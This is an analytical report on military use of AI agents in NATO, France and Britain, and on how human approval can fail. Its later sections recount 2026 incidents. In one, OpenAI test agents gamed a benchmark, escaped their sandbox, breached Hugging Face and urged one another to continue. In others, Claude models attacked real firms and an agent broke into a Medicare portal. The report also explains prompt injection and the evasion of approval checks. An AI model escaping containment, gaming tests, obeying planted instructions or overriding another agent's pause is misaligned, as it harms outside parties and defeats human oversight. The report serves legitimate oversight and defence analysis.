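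*Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), a slide presentation by SHAPE's chief data officer, describes two staff jobs that use AI. One is working out the enemy's order of battle, the list of its units and where they are. Software picks out the people, places and equipment named in intelligence reports, suggests how they are related, and links them in a graph that planners can load into a wargame. The other is checking whether NATO has the forces to carry out a plan. Member countries send readiness data in inconsistent formats, an AI tool cleans it, and staff ask a language model questions about the result.

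Both tools are advisory, but a mistake in either could affect a plan. Gustave proposes software that recognizes duplicate entries despite different names, such as a "4th Tank Regiment" and a "4 TR" that two countries report in the same area. If it merges two regiments that are really separate, every wargame that uses the list will have one enemy regiment too few.

### An agent for exercises

The clearest evidence of an agent at NATO comes from its training exercises. Exercise staff write a long script of events, called injects, such as a report that saboteurs have cut a railway line. The headquarters in training must respond to them. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which is responsible for NATO's training and development, describes two Maven tools for this work in *AI in Audacious Training* (2026). One drafts a storyline and a set of injects, which planners edit. The other proposes how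 the opponent would react to the trainees' actions.

During the exercise LOYAL LEDA 2026, a small team set up what the command calls a dedicated AI agent. They gave it the exercise's reference documents and used it to help generate events during the unscripted phase. The agent resembles those that US staff build on GenAI.mil. The command says exercise staff review, edit and approve what the AI generates, and it does not mention any tool that would have let the agent send events to the trainees itself.

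Exercises are a sensible place to start using AI agents, because an implausible inject wastes some training time and the people who wrote the scenario can easily recognize one. There is less reason to expect the same tools to predict a real opponent. Software that plays the enemy in an exercise only has to be credible to the staff, who may find a familiar mistake more credible than a surprising move.

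NATO has not yet published figures on whether the tools help. The two training centers involved planned to compare the old and new methods by measures such as scripting time, the opponent's response time and staff workload, and to have experts judge the quality of the events. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre tested automated scripting and enemy responses in STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026, but its announcement included no results. In January, a data manager there said that developers could show users a working tool within days, and that feedback helped them see where "we need a human touch" (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises*, 2026).

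It is less clear whether operational headquarters also have agents. One of Gustave's diagrams includes "AI Agents" among the services around Maven, with no description of what they do. Another shows connections to Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which also links language models to the US version of Maven, so NATO staff may already be able to build agents. Elsewhere in the slides, however, "agents" refers to simulated players that compete and learn tactics by trial and error, an older technique unrelated to using office or military software.

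### Permissions for 32 countries

An agent at NATO would have to respect rules that a US agent mostly does not face. Countries that share intelligence with the alliance can restrict who sees it and how it is used. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's AI chief, gave AFCEA the example of a commercial image that a country has marked "not for targeting." Maven can tag the image with that restriction, which keeps it out of the targeting screens so that users cannot include it by accident.

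The tag protects the image but does not automatically carry over to text an agent writes about it. Suppose an agent with access to the image writes in a summary that two launchers are parked beside a school. If the harness does not copy the tag to the summary, that information could reach the targeting staff even though the image never does. To prevent this, the harness would have to give each new document every restriction on anything the agent had read. After a wide search, the summary might then be so restricted that hardly anyone could open it.

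An agent that runs under the account of the officer who started it can read everything that officer can, including material irrelevant to the task. If the agent has its own account, administrators can give it less access and distinguish its actions from the officer's in the logs. Gustave shows that NATO's Maven already sets permissions by user and by item of data, so it has the means to do this.

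The five-country guidance of May 2026 favors narrow permissions and human approval of risky actions, but it does not bind armed forces. Only three of NATO's 32 members helped write it, and a defense ministry can either order its own forces to follow it or ignore it. The guidance would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so an agent could write events for an exercise but could not help choose a target.

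### OpenAI's models and the Crossed Swords exercise

NATO's cyber defenders use more advanced models than its planners do. NCIA gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models through Daybreak, a program for vetted defenders. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the institutions use the models to review code, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes. OpenAI said in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month.

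That total of 300 billion tokens is too large for people typing questions. If a typical chatbot exchange takes 2,000 tokens, it would cover 150 million exchanges, or 15,000 a month for each of 10,000 people. If an agent's log search takes 2.5 million tokens, as in the Army Cyber Command example, it would cover about 120,000 searches, or 4,000 a day. NATO is therefore probably running agents or other automated jobs on a large scale. However, the figure is a monthly peak, and we can't tell from it whether any of this software can change a live network.

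Participants in Crossed Swords, an exercise held in Tallinn from November 2 to 6, used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research and training center, organized the exercise. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (2025), by Dall and Hladky of the center's staff, reports attendance of about 240 people from 40 nations and describes AI experiments in the 2025 edition, so the center had at least a year's experience with AI.

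Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, described the event as training for offensive operations, although OpenAI presents Daybreak as a program for defenders. The two uses overlap because finding and confirming a flaw is much of the work of attacking it, so whether the use is defensive depends on whose network the operator targets. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, wrote that operators "built and deployed" agents, but they did so within an exercise. None of these accounts reports how often the agents succeeded or how often people had to stop them.

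Civilian agencies offer better results. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and its emergency response team examined 27 software projects with several companies' models. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent, or about 84. That rate is high, but it does not count flaws the models missed, and the review covered source code rather than running systems. Poland's response team found six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment with help from OpenAI's models. Zorz reported that the team's researchers directed the search and checked each finding on real devices. The manufacturer has fixed the flaws. France's cyber agency and national agencies in Germany also have access to Daybreak. For Germany, this is evidence that a government agency uses advanced models, but not that the armed forces use agents.

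Demand is likely to grow. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that NATO's spending on cyber defense has increased tenfold and that attackers used AI in recent intrusions into US and Canadian systems.

### France and Britain

France is building Arcadia, its own alternative to Maven, with Mistral AI, Airbus, Thales and Safran.AI. General Patrick Justel, the French Army's deputy chief of staff, asked whether allies should adopt the American system "blindly," Ruitenberg reported. The army had already used Arcadia in exercises in Romania and France, and planned to connect it to allied systems at a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026. That exercise tests whether systems can exchange data, so success there would not show that Arcadia gives commanders good advice.

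The French Army also has a language model for staff officers, named Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff. By these descriptions, either Berthier or the command system France is testing could become the basis for agents.

Britain's main plan is the Digital Targeting Web, which the government promised for 2027 in the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025. It set aside more than £1 billion for the web and related systems. The web would connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services so that, for example, an aircraft or drone could strike a threat that a ship had detected. The British Army tested Project ASGARD, an early contribution to the web, during an exercise in Estonia in May 2025. ASGARD combines drones and other sensors with software that helps soldiers find and strike targets.

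Neither project needs an agent, because ordinary software can pass a radar contact from a ship to an aircraft, and image recognition can label a tank. But a fast connection between a sensor and a weapon makes any agent added later more consequential, because one account could then reach both. The British evidence so far consists of a plan for a network and a trial of some of its parts. The AI wargame that David led at Oxford Brookes University in November was a NATO experiment, although it took place in England.

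| Program | What the AI can read | What it can change | Who approves | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Maven, staff tools | Data from member countries and at least 15 systems, subject to permissions | Drafts, lists and answers | Staff decide what to use | In use |
| LOYAL LEDA agent | Exercise documents | Draft events | Exercise staff | Tried in one exercise |
| NATO cyber defense with OpenAI | Code and records of suspicious activity | Not public for live networks | Not public | In use |
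| Crossed Swords agents | Exercise networks | Exercise networks | People oversee; details not public | Tested |
| France's Arcadia and Berthier | Battlefield data; staff documents | Not public | Not public | Arcadia in exercises; Berthier developed |
| Britain's Digital Targeting Web | Sensor data from all services | Would link to weapons; no agent described | Not settled in public | Planned for 2027 |

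### American suppliers and national control

NATO chose Palantir while its members were arguing with Washington over tariffs and Ukraine, as Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted. The choice was still contentious in June 2026, when, according to AFCEA, the Dutch House of Representatives called for a European alternative to Palantir within two years.

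David answers that NATO has "full sovereignty" over the system because it owns the data and the servers and controls every software update. This answers the fear that Palantir could read or sell the data well, but it is less convincing about NATO's dependence on the company. If Palantir stopped supplying updates, NATO could keep running its current version, but someone would need to repair it and adapt it to new systems. According to AFCEA, Palantir's engineers provide the software and NATO's own staff build applications on top of it.

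Justel said that Maven had not adopted Federated Mission Networking, NATO's rules for connecting national systems in a coalition. Palantir told Ruitenberg that the system follows the "principles" of those rules and already meets two of the data-security standards behind them. Palantir and SHAPE both said that they were still working toward certification, so Justel was right that the work was unfinished, and the dispute over technical standards is fairly narrow. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reported David's claim that Maven complies with STANAG 4774 and 4778, the NATO standards for writing security labels and attaching them to data. An AI agent would depend on those labels to determine what data it may pass on.

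NATO's Maven platform runs Mistral Small, from France, and Meta's Llama. Safran's AI is also connected to it, so French companies supply both Maven and its French rival. Mistral and Meta let customers download these models, so NATO can keep them on its own servers even if a supplier or government objects. But the two models are much weaker than the best ones available, which makes them more likely to go wrong somewhere in a long task.

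OpenAI's Daybreak program gives NATO's cyber teams some of the strongest models, but OpenAI decides who may use it and could withdraw access. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could negotiate with other American companies as their largest government customer. A small ally would have less influence over them. Dylan Browne, who heads NCIA, said the agency would use what it learned about costs to "evaluate competing solutions." He said in EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026) that NATO leaders have also agreed to set up a shared transatlantic cloud for military use and to adopt advanced models.

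The allies have also disclosed fewer agents than the United States. US staff have built more than 100,000 on GenAI.mil, though many probably saw little use. NATO has described one agent in an exercise and an unstated number at Crossed Swords. NATO bought and approved Maven quickly by its own standards, and the system reached full technical capability about 15 months after the purchase.

Its officers want to use AI for much more than drafting exercise events. David told an audience in Brussels that his team was connecting a multinational "sensor-shooter kill chain." Lubecke said "the machine has to talk straight to another machine," with people involved only when necessary but able to change the outcome if a fight is going badly. This would be on-the-loop supervision across forces whose governments may have different rules about who can approve a strike.

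## AI agents that broke out of test environments in 2026

Some NATO officers want machines to pass work to one another, with people stepping in only when necessary. The best public evidence of what can go wrong when agents work together under little supervision comes from AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in their security tests had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission, and more disclosures followed.

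### The attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into its servers. It did not know which model was responsible. The agents had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

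OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It intended the agents to work separately and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they instead left notes for one another in a shared internal service, reached the internet and searched for the answers to their test. Between July 10 and 13, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first announcement that the agents also used accounts on four other online services.

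The agents were trying to cheat on a very hard test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes were among those 198. Many agents had found the answer they needed days earlier, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. It did not, so the extra hacking did not raise their scores.

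OpenAI missed earlier warnings. One internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The people in charge of the repair did not know about the notes, but rebuilding the service happened to erase them. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents were leaving notes again. OpenAI's security staff did not uncover the activity until July 19. Agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

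### Other cases

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's announcement and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. The models did not have to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs such tests, had left the test machines online. The models had been told the machines were offline. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran before the registry removed it.

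Models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised real systems during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 sent deceptive emails to real software developers during a test that allowed internet access.

An agent can also enter someone else's system during ordinary work. OpenAI researchers asked an agent to study public spending on medicine, and on June 19 it broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It retrieved non-public files, though the government has found no evidence that it accessed personal information. OpenAI notified the agency 83 days later by emailing an inbox for tips from the public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

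| When | Agents | Who was affected | Internet access | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Three Claude models in Irregular's tests | Three organizations | Open by mistake | Anthropic, in July |
| June 19 | An OpenAI research agent | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Allowed | OpenAI, by August 12 |
| July | OpenAI models in a hacking test | Hugging Face and accounts on four other services | Blocked, but the agents got around the block | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
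| Reported in August | Mythos 5 in a UK government test | Real software developers | Allowed | The institute running the test |

The table is incomplete. Anthropic disclosed a further incident in September, and OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed another, in which its agents posted on outside websites. Researchers had found about 17,000 of the agents' posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

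The companies disagree about what failed. OpenAI's technical report, which CyberScoop quoted, describes the Hugging Face attack as a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as much as of security. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the incidents in its tests. Anthropic also considers its cases mainly operational failures, because the models had reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. That explanation is weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, because in all four of its runs the model recognized in its written reasoning that the target was a real company and continued the attack.

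### How governments responded

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare breach "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review, which will consider new laws and whether anyone committed an offense (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that company officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published its findings and notified those affected, and that every major AI lab had the same problem.

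The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. It may open formal investigations in December or January, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). However, the EU's AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers these tests. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that existing transparency laws in the United States would not have required companies to report these events.

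Much of the public record of these incidents depends on what companies chose to publish and on complaints from outsiders. If a military agent acted outside its limits on a classified network, there might be no outside victim to complain.

### What the Army took from it

On August 20, the day the Army asked companies for the IRON system, Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, called the Hugging Face attack a "reality check." According to DefenseScoop, Sok noted that the attack was unintended and asked the audience to imagine what an adversary could do on purpose. This is a good argument for faster defenses. The attack is also a reason to worry about the agents the Army is asking for, because the agents in this case belonged to a company that was testing its own models.

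Military agents would work under different conditions, some of which should help. For example, Army Cyber Command gives each agent a narrow work role, though an agent can still act outside its role. OpenAI's agents only had to pass a test, and they used other people's servers in pursuit of that goal. Limits on tools and accounts offer more protection than a narrow role. An agent hunting for intruders may also have an impossible task, because there may be no intruder. If its training rewards only discoveries, it may learn to search where it should not or to report something false, so "nothing found" has to be an acceptable answer.

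The command's agents also use different models. A weaker model is less likely to find a new way out of a sandbox, and the strongest model in OpenAI's test did most of the damage. But the Claude models needed only basic techniques once they were online, and only the newest of the three stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, but choosing an older or smaller model could reduce both an agent's skill and its judgment.

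Separate networks are probably the strongest protection for outsiders. An agent on SIPRNet, the Secret network, has no ordinary route to a company's website, but it could still do harm inside SIPRNet. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, which would have been serious even if they had never reached the internet. Someone also has to check that the networks are separate, because in Irregular's tests both Anthropic and Irregular wrongly believed the machines were offline.

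The last difference is human checking. Army Cyber Command's agent teams check in with people daily. If the agents at Hugging Face carried out 20,000 actions over two days, a daily check would have come after about 10,000 of them. Continuous monitoring would be faster, but it requires computing power, and Eubank has said that his command will never have enough of it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI expects its new controls, which include more monitoring by other AI models, to add about 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of its training.

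The military has not published a test of whether any of these four conditions keeps its agents within their limits. Eubank said that no agent has strayed but gave no data, and IRON's kill switch and undo function are still requirements for a prototype. A useful test would give agents tasks that are impossible within the rules, make a forbidden route to the answer easy to find, and count how many agents take it.

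Offensive agents such as those planned for ECHOTRIBBLE would have more in common with the agents in the companies' tests. They need models that do not refuse to hack, and they would probably practice on ranges full of invented targets. The Claude models mistook real companies for invented ones. An agent trained on a range could make the same mistake during an operation and treat a real hospital as part of an exercise.

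### Cheating that spreads between agents

OpenAI's agents also influenced one another. While considering whether to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of four behavior patterns that contributed to the attack.

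Agents also picked up ways of cheating from each other. Those that had found a route to the internet described it in the shared notes, which helped others get online. Agents running on a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the research model's attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents did not always influence each other, however, and one complained in the notes that others had ignored its requests to pause.

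Agents were sharing data without permission before the attack. OpenAI found that they did so increasingly over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model. The company believes this behavior grew out of other training, in which agents were supposed to work together. This evidence comes from one company's review of its own models, not from a controlled experiment, so it does not show how often an honest agent starts cheating after it sees another agent cheat.

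For a team of military agents, cheating might mean marking a computer as clean without examining it. Suppose one agent does this for 2 percent of computers and a second agent reviews its work. If the second agent also skips 2 percent, independently of the first, both will skip only 0.04 percent of the computers. But if the second agent sees the first one's shortcut and copies it half the time, both will skip 1 percent, or 25 times as many. A commander who thought that two agents had checked every computer would be much too confident.

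The Army's agents may be less prone to this. OpenAI's agents ran on frontier models, which Army Cyber Command says it has avoided, and agents with strict instructions and few tools may have less opportunity to cheat. But teams of military agents have to share findings to be useful, so an agent that hunts for intruders may routinely read what others have written, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find their own way to do that.

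If a person rejects one agent's work but leaves it in the shared record, other agents may still copy it. Developers could hide rejected work from the other agents and have reviewing agents examine the original evidence before they see anyone else's conclusion.

### Instructions planted by outsiders

An agent that accepts a goal from another agent may also accept one from an enemy. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. This works because the harness sends the model the user's request, the system's rules and the contents of the email as one long text. Labels can mark each part, but the model may still follow instructions in the email.

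If the model follows the outsider's planted text, it requests a tool and the harness makes the call with the agent's own account, so the outsider does not need a password. The log may then show an authorized agent using an authorized tool, with no sign of a break-in.

Dotterrer and colleagues cite success rates above 90 percent. Those rates came from experts trying to defeat particular defenses, so an ordinary malicious email would probably succeed much less often. But a military opponent would have experts too, and could keep trying. If planted text worked once in 1,000 attempts, and the attempts were independent, an intruder who could write 3,000 entries in a log that an agent reads would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

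The harm from a planted instruction depends on what the AI system that reads it can do. Suppose a contractor's email to a supply office contains a hidden line asking for next week's convoy schedule. If an assistant that can only draft text follows the line, it puts the schedule in a draft reply, which an officer can check before sending. The officer might still miss the schedule, or believe a false statement that the planted text put into a summary. An agent that can read the schedule and send email could send the schedule out before anyone checks the reply. An agent that can also change delivery orders could send the trucks to the wrong place.

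In a team of agents, the one that reads the email may copy the planted instruction into a shared note, and another agent with more permissions may act on it. Developers can reduce this risk by letting the agent that reads outside text pass on only fixed fields, such as a date, a quantity and a part number. An enemy could still supply a false quantity, but could not pass an order to the agent that controls the deliveries. But that agent would also miss any useful warning that did not fit into those fields.

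## When human approval limits an agent and when it does not

An agent that follows a planted instruction can do only what its access allows. Officials often also rely on human approval, but a headquarters can lose that safeguard without anyone deciding to remove it.

### Three grants

An agent can change a live system on its own only if somebody has granted it credentials, a connection that can make changes, and permission to use that connection without a person approving it each time. The credentials can be the agent's own or a user's. The connection could be a tool that can place orders as well as look up stock.

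A unit setting up an agent to reorder spare parts, for example, can withhold any one of these three and still grant the other two.

| What the unit withholds | What happens when the agent tries to order | How the limit could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The supply system refuses the sign-in | Someone left a password in a file the agent can read |
| A connection that can make changes | The agent sees stock levels but has no tool for ordering | It has an email tool, and the depot accepts orders by email |
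| Permission to act alone | The harness holds the order until an officer approves it | The officer approves without reading |

None of this depends on how capable the model is. If the unit switched to a much stronger model, the supply system would still reject the sign-in. A weak model with all three grants could order parts, though it might order the wrong ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang," meaning its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Capability does affect how strong the unit's limits have to be, as the escape of OpenAI's agents showed.

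An agent that waits for approval differs somewhat from an adviser because it already has the credentials and connection it needs to act, and lacks only permission. Somebody may only have to change a setting or click "don't ask again" to let it act alone, whereas a read-only agent can't place orders until somebody sets up a new tool and an account that can use it.

### Six hundred actions an hour

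Approval also takes time. Suppose an agent proposes 600 actions an hour on a network, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to read each one, look at the evidence and decide. One person can review 120 an hour, or a fifth of them. After an eight-hour shift, 3,840 actions are still waiting, which would take the same person another 32 hours to review.

A command could add reviewers. Five at a time could keep up if none of them took a break. Covering the whole day would take 15 eight-hour shifts a day, or 21 people working five shifts a week, before allowing for leave. That is about twice as many people as Army Cyber Command had in the task force that builds its agents. A command that wanted agents because it was short of staff would have trouble finding that many reviewers.

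Even when slowed to 120 actions an hour, the agent and its reviewer together are 20 times as fast as a person who needs ten minutes to do each one by hand. That is fast enough for most office work, but it may be too slow during an automated attack.

Approval by category is probably the best choice for most work. If 540 of the 600 actions are searches that change nothing, the headquarters can allow those without review, and the reviewer has a minute for each of the other 60. Project Griffin's confidence thresholds are a version of this. Whoever defines the categories then makes the important decision, and a category can be much broader than it looks. Some programmers give Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, standing permission to run any Python program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats this as practically the same as permission to run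 any command, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission of some kind.

Finally, the reviewer can approve actions without reading them. At 600 actions an hour, the reviewer has six seconds for each, enough to click a button but not to look at evidence. The log will contain 600 human approvals, just as it would if five people had read everything carefully. A conscientious reviewer who falls behind can drift into this without choosing to.

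### How often people catch a dangerous request

Coding agents provide the best measurements of this drift because they make millions of approval requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its requests to take an action, but reject 39 percent of the whole plans it presents. Most of the action requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests switched off.

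Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a similar effect among operators of a medical machine. The machine stopped so often for trivial errors that they got used to pressing "P" to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and one operator unknowingly gave repeated overdoses.

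Suppose six of the 600 hourly actions in the earlier example are dangerous. If five reviewers go through all 600 but catch 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones, they will stop fewer than one an hour. One careful reviewer reading a random 120 would see an average of 1.2 dangerous actions an hour, and would stop more than the five do by catching 70 percent of them. Adding reviewers therefore does little good if they stop paying attention.

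The testers had less reason to be careful than a soldier on a live network, since they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was introducing *auto mode*, in which an automated check replaces most requests for approval. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so a tired human reviewing those commands would have stopped few of them.

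The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

An automated check could still be a good first filter. If it sent only the 12 most worrying of the 600 actions to a person, that person would have five minutes for each. But if it missed 11 percent of the dangerous actions, as it did in the experiment, about 16 a day would get through in this example. An enemy could also search for the kinds of action the check misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this for two weeks, and 7 percent of its attacks got past the check even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still advises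 people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to keep supervising it but move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*, that share rose to more than 40 percent among users with about 750 sessions, but they also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5 percent to about 9 percent. This way of supervising is reasonable when a programmer can undo a mistake, but much less reasonable when the agent can cut off a headquarters.

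### Wrong advice about an aircraft

Research on military decisions has mostly been about how people respond to a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing shape to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, each shown for seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

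People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after about 20 percent of the AI's opinions, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. The differences are modest, and the figures do not measure mistakes, because changing an answer was often right. Participants were also more likely to follow an adviser described as having had "extensive testing and training." An official statement that a system has passed its tests may therefore make reviewers less likely to question it, even when it is wrong.

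Training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's opinion against the picture, the cadets switched to that opinion an estimated 8 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 18 percent for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for age, sex, AI background and practice scores.

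This is the best evidence that officers may resist bad advice better than civilians, but it does not show that West Point's teaching was the reason. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent correct in practice, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. The statistical adjustment may not remove all of that advantage.

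Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. The number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change, so it may not indicate a serious problem of people rejecting good advice.

Neither experiment closely resembles approving an agent's actions. Participants made ten decisions and gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. An officer who approves an agent's requests may make hundreds of decisions and usually sees the agent's answer first. For the most serious actions, a command could copy the experiments by showing reviewers the evidence and asking for their decision before revealing the agent's proposal. This would take longer, but it would make it harder to approve a request without thinking.

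### The Patriot errors of 2003

The Army's Patriot air defense system could fire on its own decades before language-model agents existed. A person must authorize each launch in its semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army psychologist, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

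During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the Patriot missile system's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, killing three people. After the system shot down a British Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system still had permission to fire but could not launch while they were on standby.

Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready," intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F-18. The officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The same kind of mistake could happen with an agent if one office controls its network connection and another controls what it may do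 without approval. The office that reconnects the agent needs to know which actions it will be able to take without approval.

Accounts differ on how automated the Patriot batteries were during the incidents. Breaking Defense reports that they were in automatic mode when the Tornado was hit, and Hawley says the same about the F-18. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* says that in some of the incidents the system was only semi-automatic and a person confirmed the wrong target. If CSET is right, requiring human approval did not prevent the mistake in those cases. Army guidance made automatic mode the default, and investigators criticized the training for its "rote drills." Hawley concluded that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with "a warm body at the system's control station."

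The crews were also in no position to question the sensor readings, even after conditions had changed. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automatic firing would have made more sense under heavy missile attack, but the United States and its allies already controlled the air. An Army general described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A person reviewing 600 requests an hour has the opposite workload, but may be no more alert when a dangerous request appears.

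After a Patriot unit shot down an F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Patriot units did not fire again in that campaign, and there were no more such accidents. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came either. These missiles often arrive too quickly for that kind of approval, so the rule left Patriot largely unable to serve its main purpose of stopping them.

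Giving people the final decision can also cause disasters. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a Navy cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, the ship's Aegis air defense system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported it as military and descending.

### Limits that do not need an alert reviewer

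Armed forces can restrict what an agent is able to do, in addition to requiring approval. An agent whose account cannot delete records will be unable to do so even if a tired reviewer approves the deletion. A read-only connection removes the need to approve changes, although the agent can still mislead people or reveal information. These restrictions work if the agent cannot alter them, it has no other tool that can do the same thing, and somebody has tested them. The companies whose test machines were accidentally connected to the internet had not tested their restrictions.

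People can review an agent's actions afterwards if those actions can be reversed. Suppose the spare-parts agent places orders all day but the depot ships nothing until six in the evening. An officer can check the whole list at five, when a duplicate order or an absurd quantity is easier to spot than in a stream of separate requests. This works only if no person or software, including the depot's own, acts on the orders before then.

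A person can also approve a plan once and let ordinary software enforce its limits, such as a cap on how many computers an agent may isolate. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests they read plans more closely, though many rejections may be a matter of taste. Approving a plan once suits work that an officer can describe in advance, but it suits a search for an intruder less well because nobody knows at the start which computers will matter.

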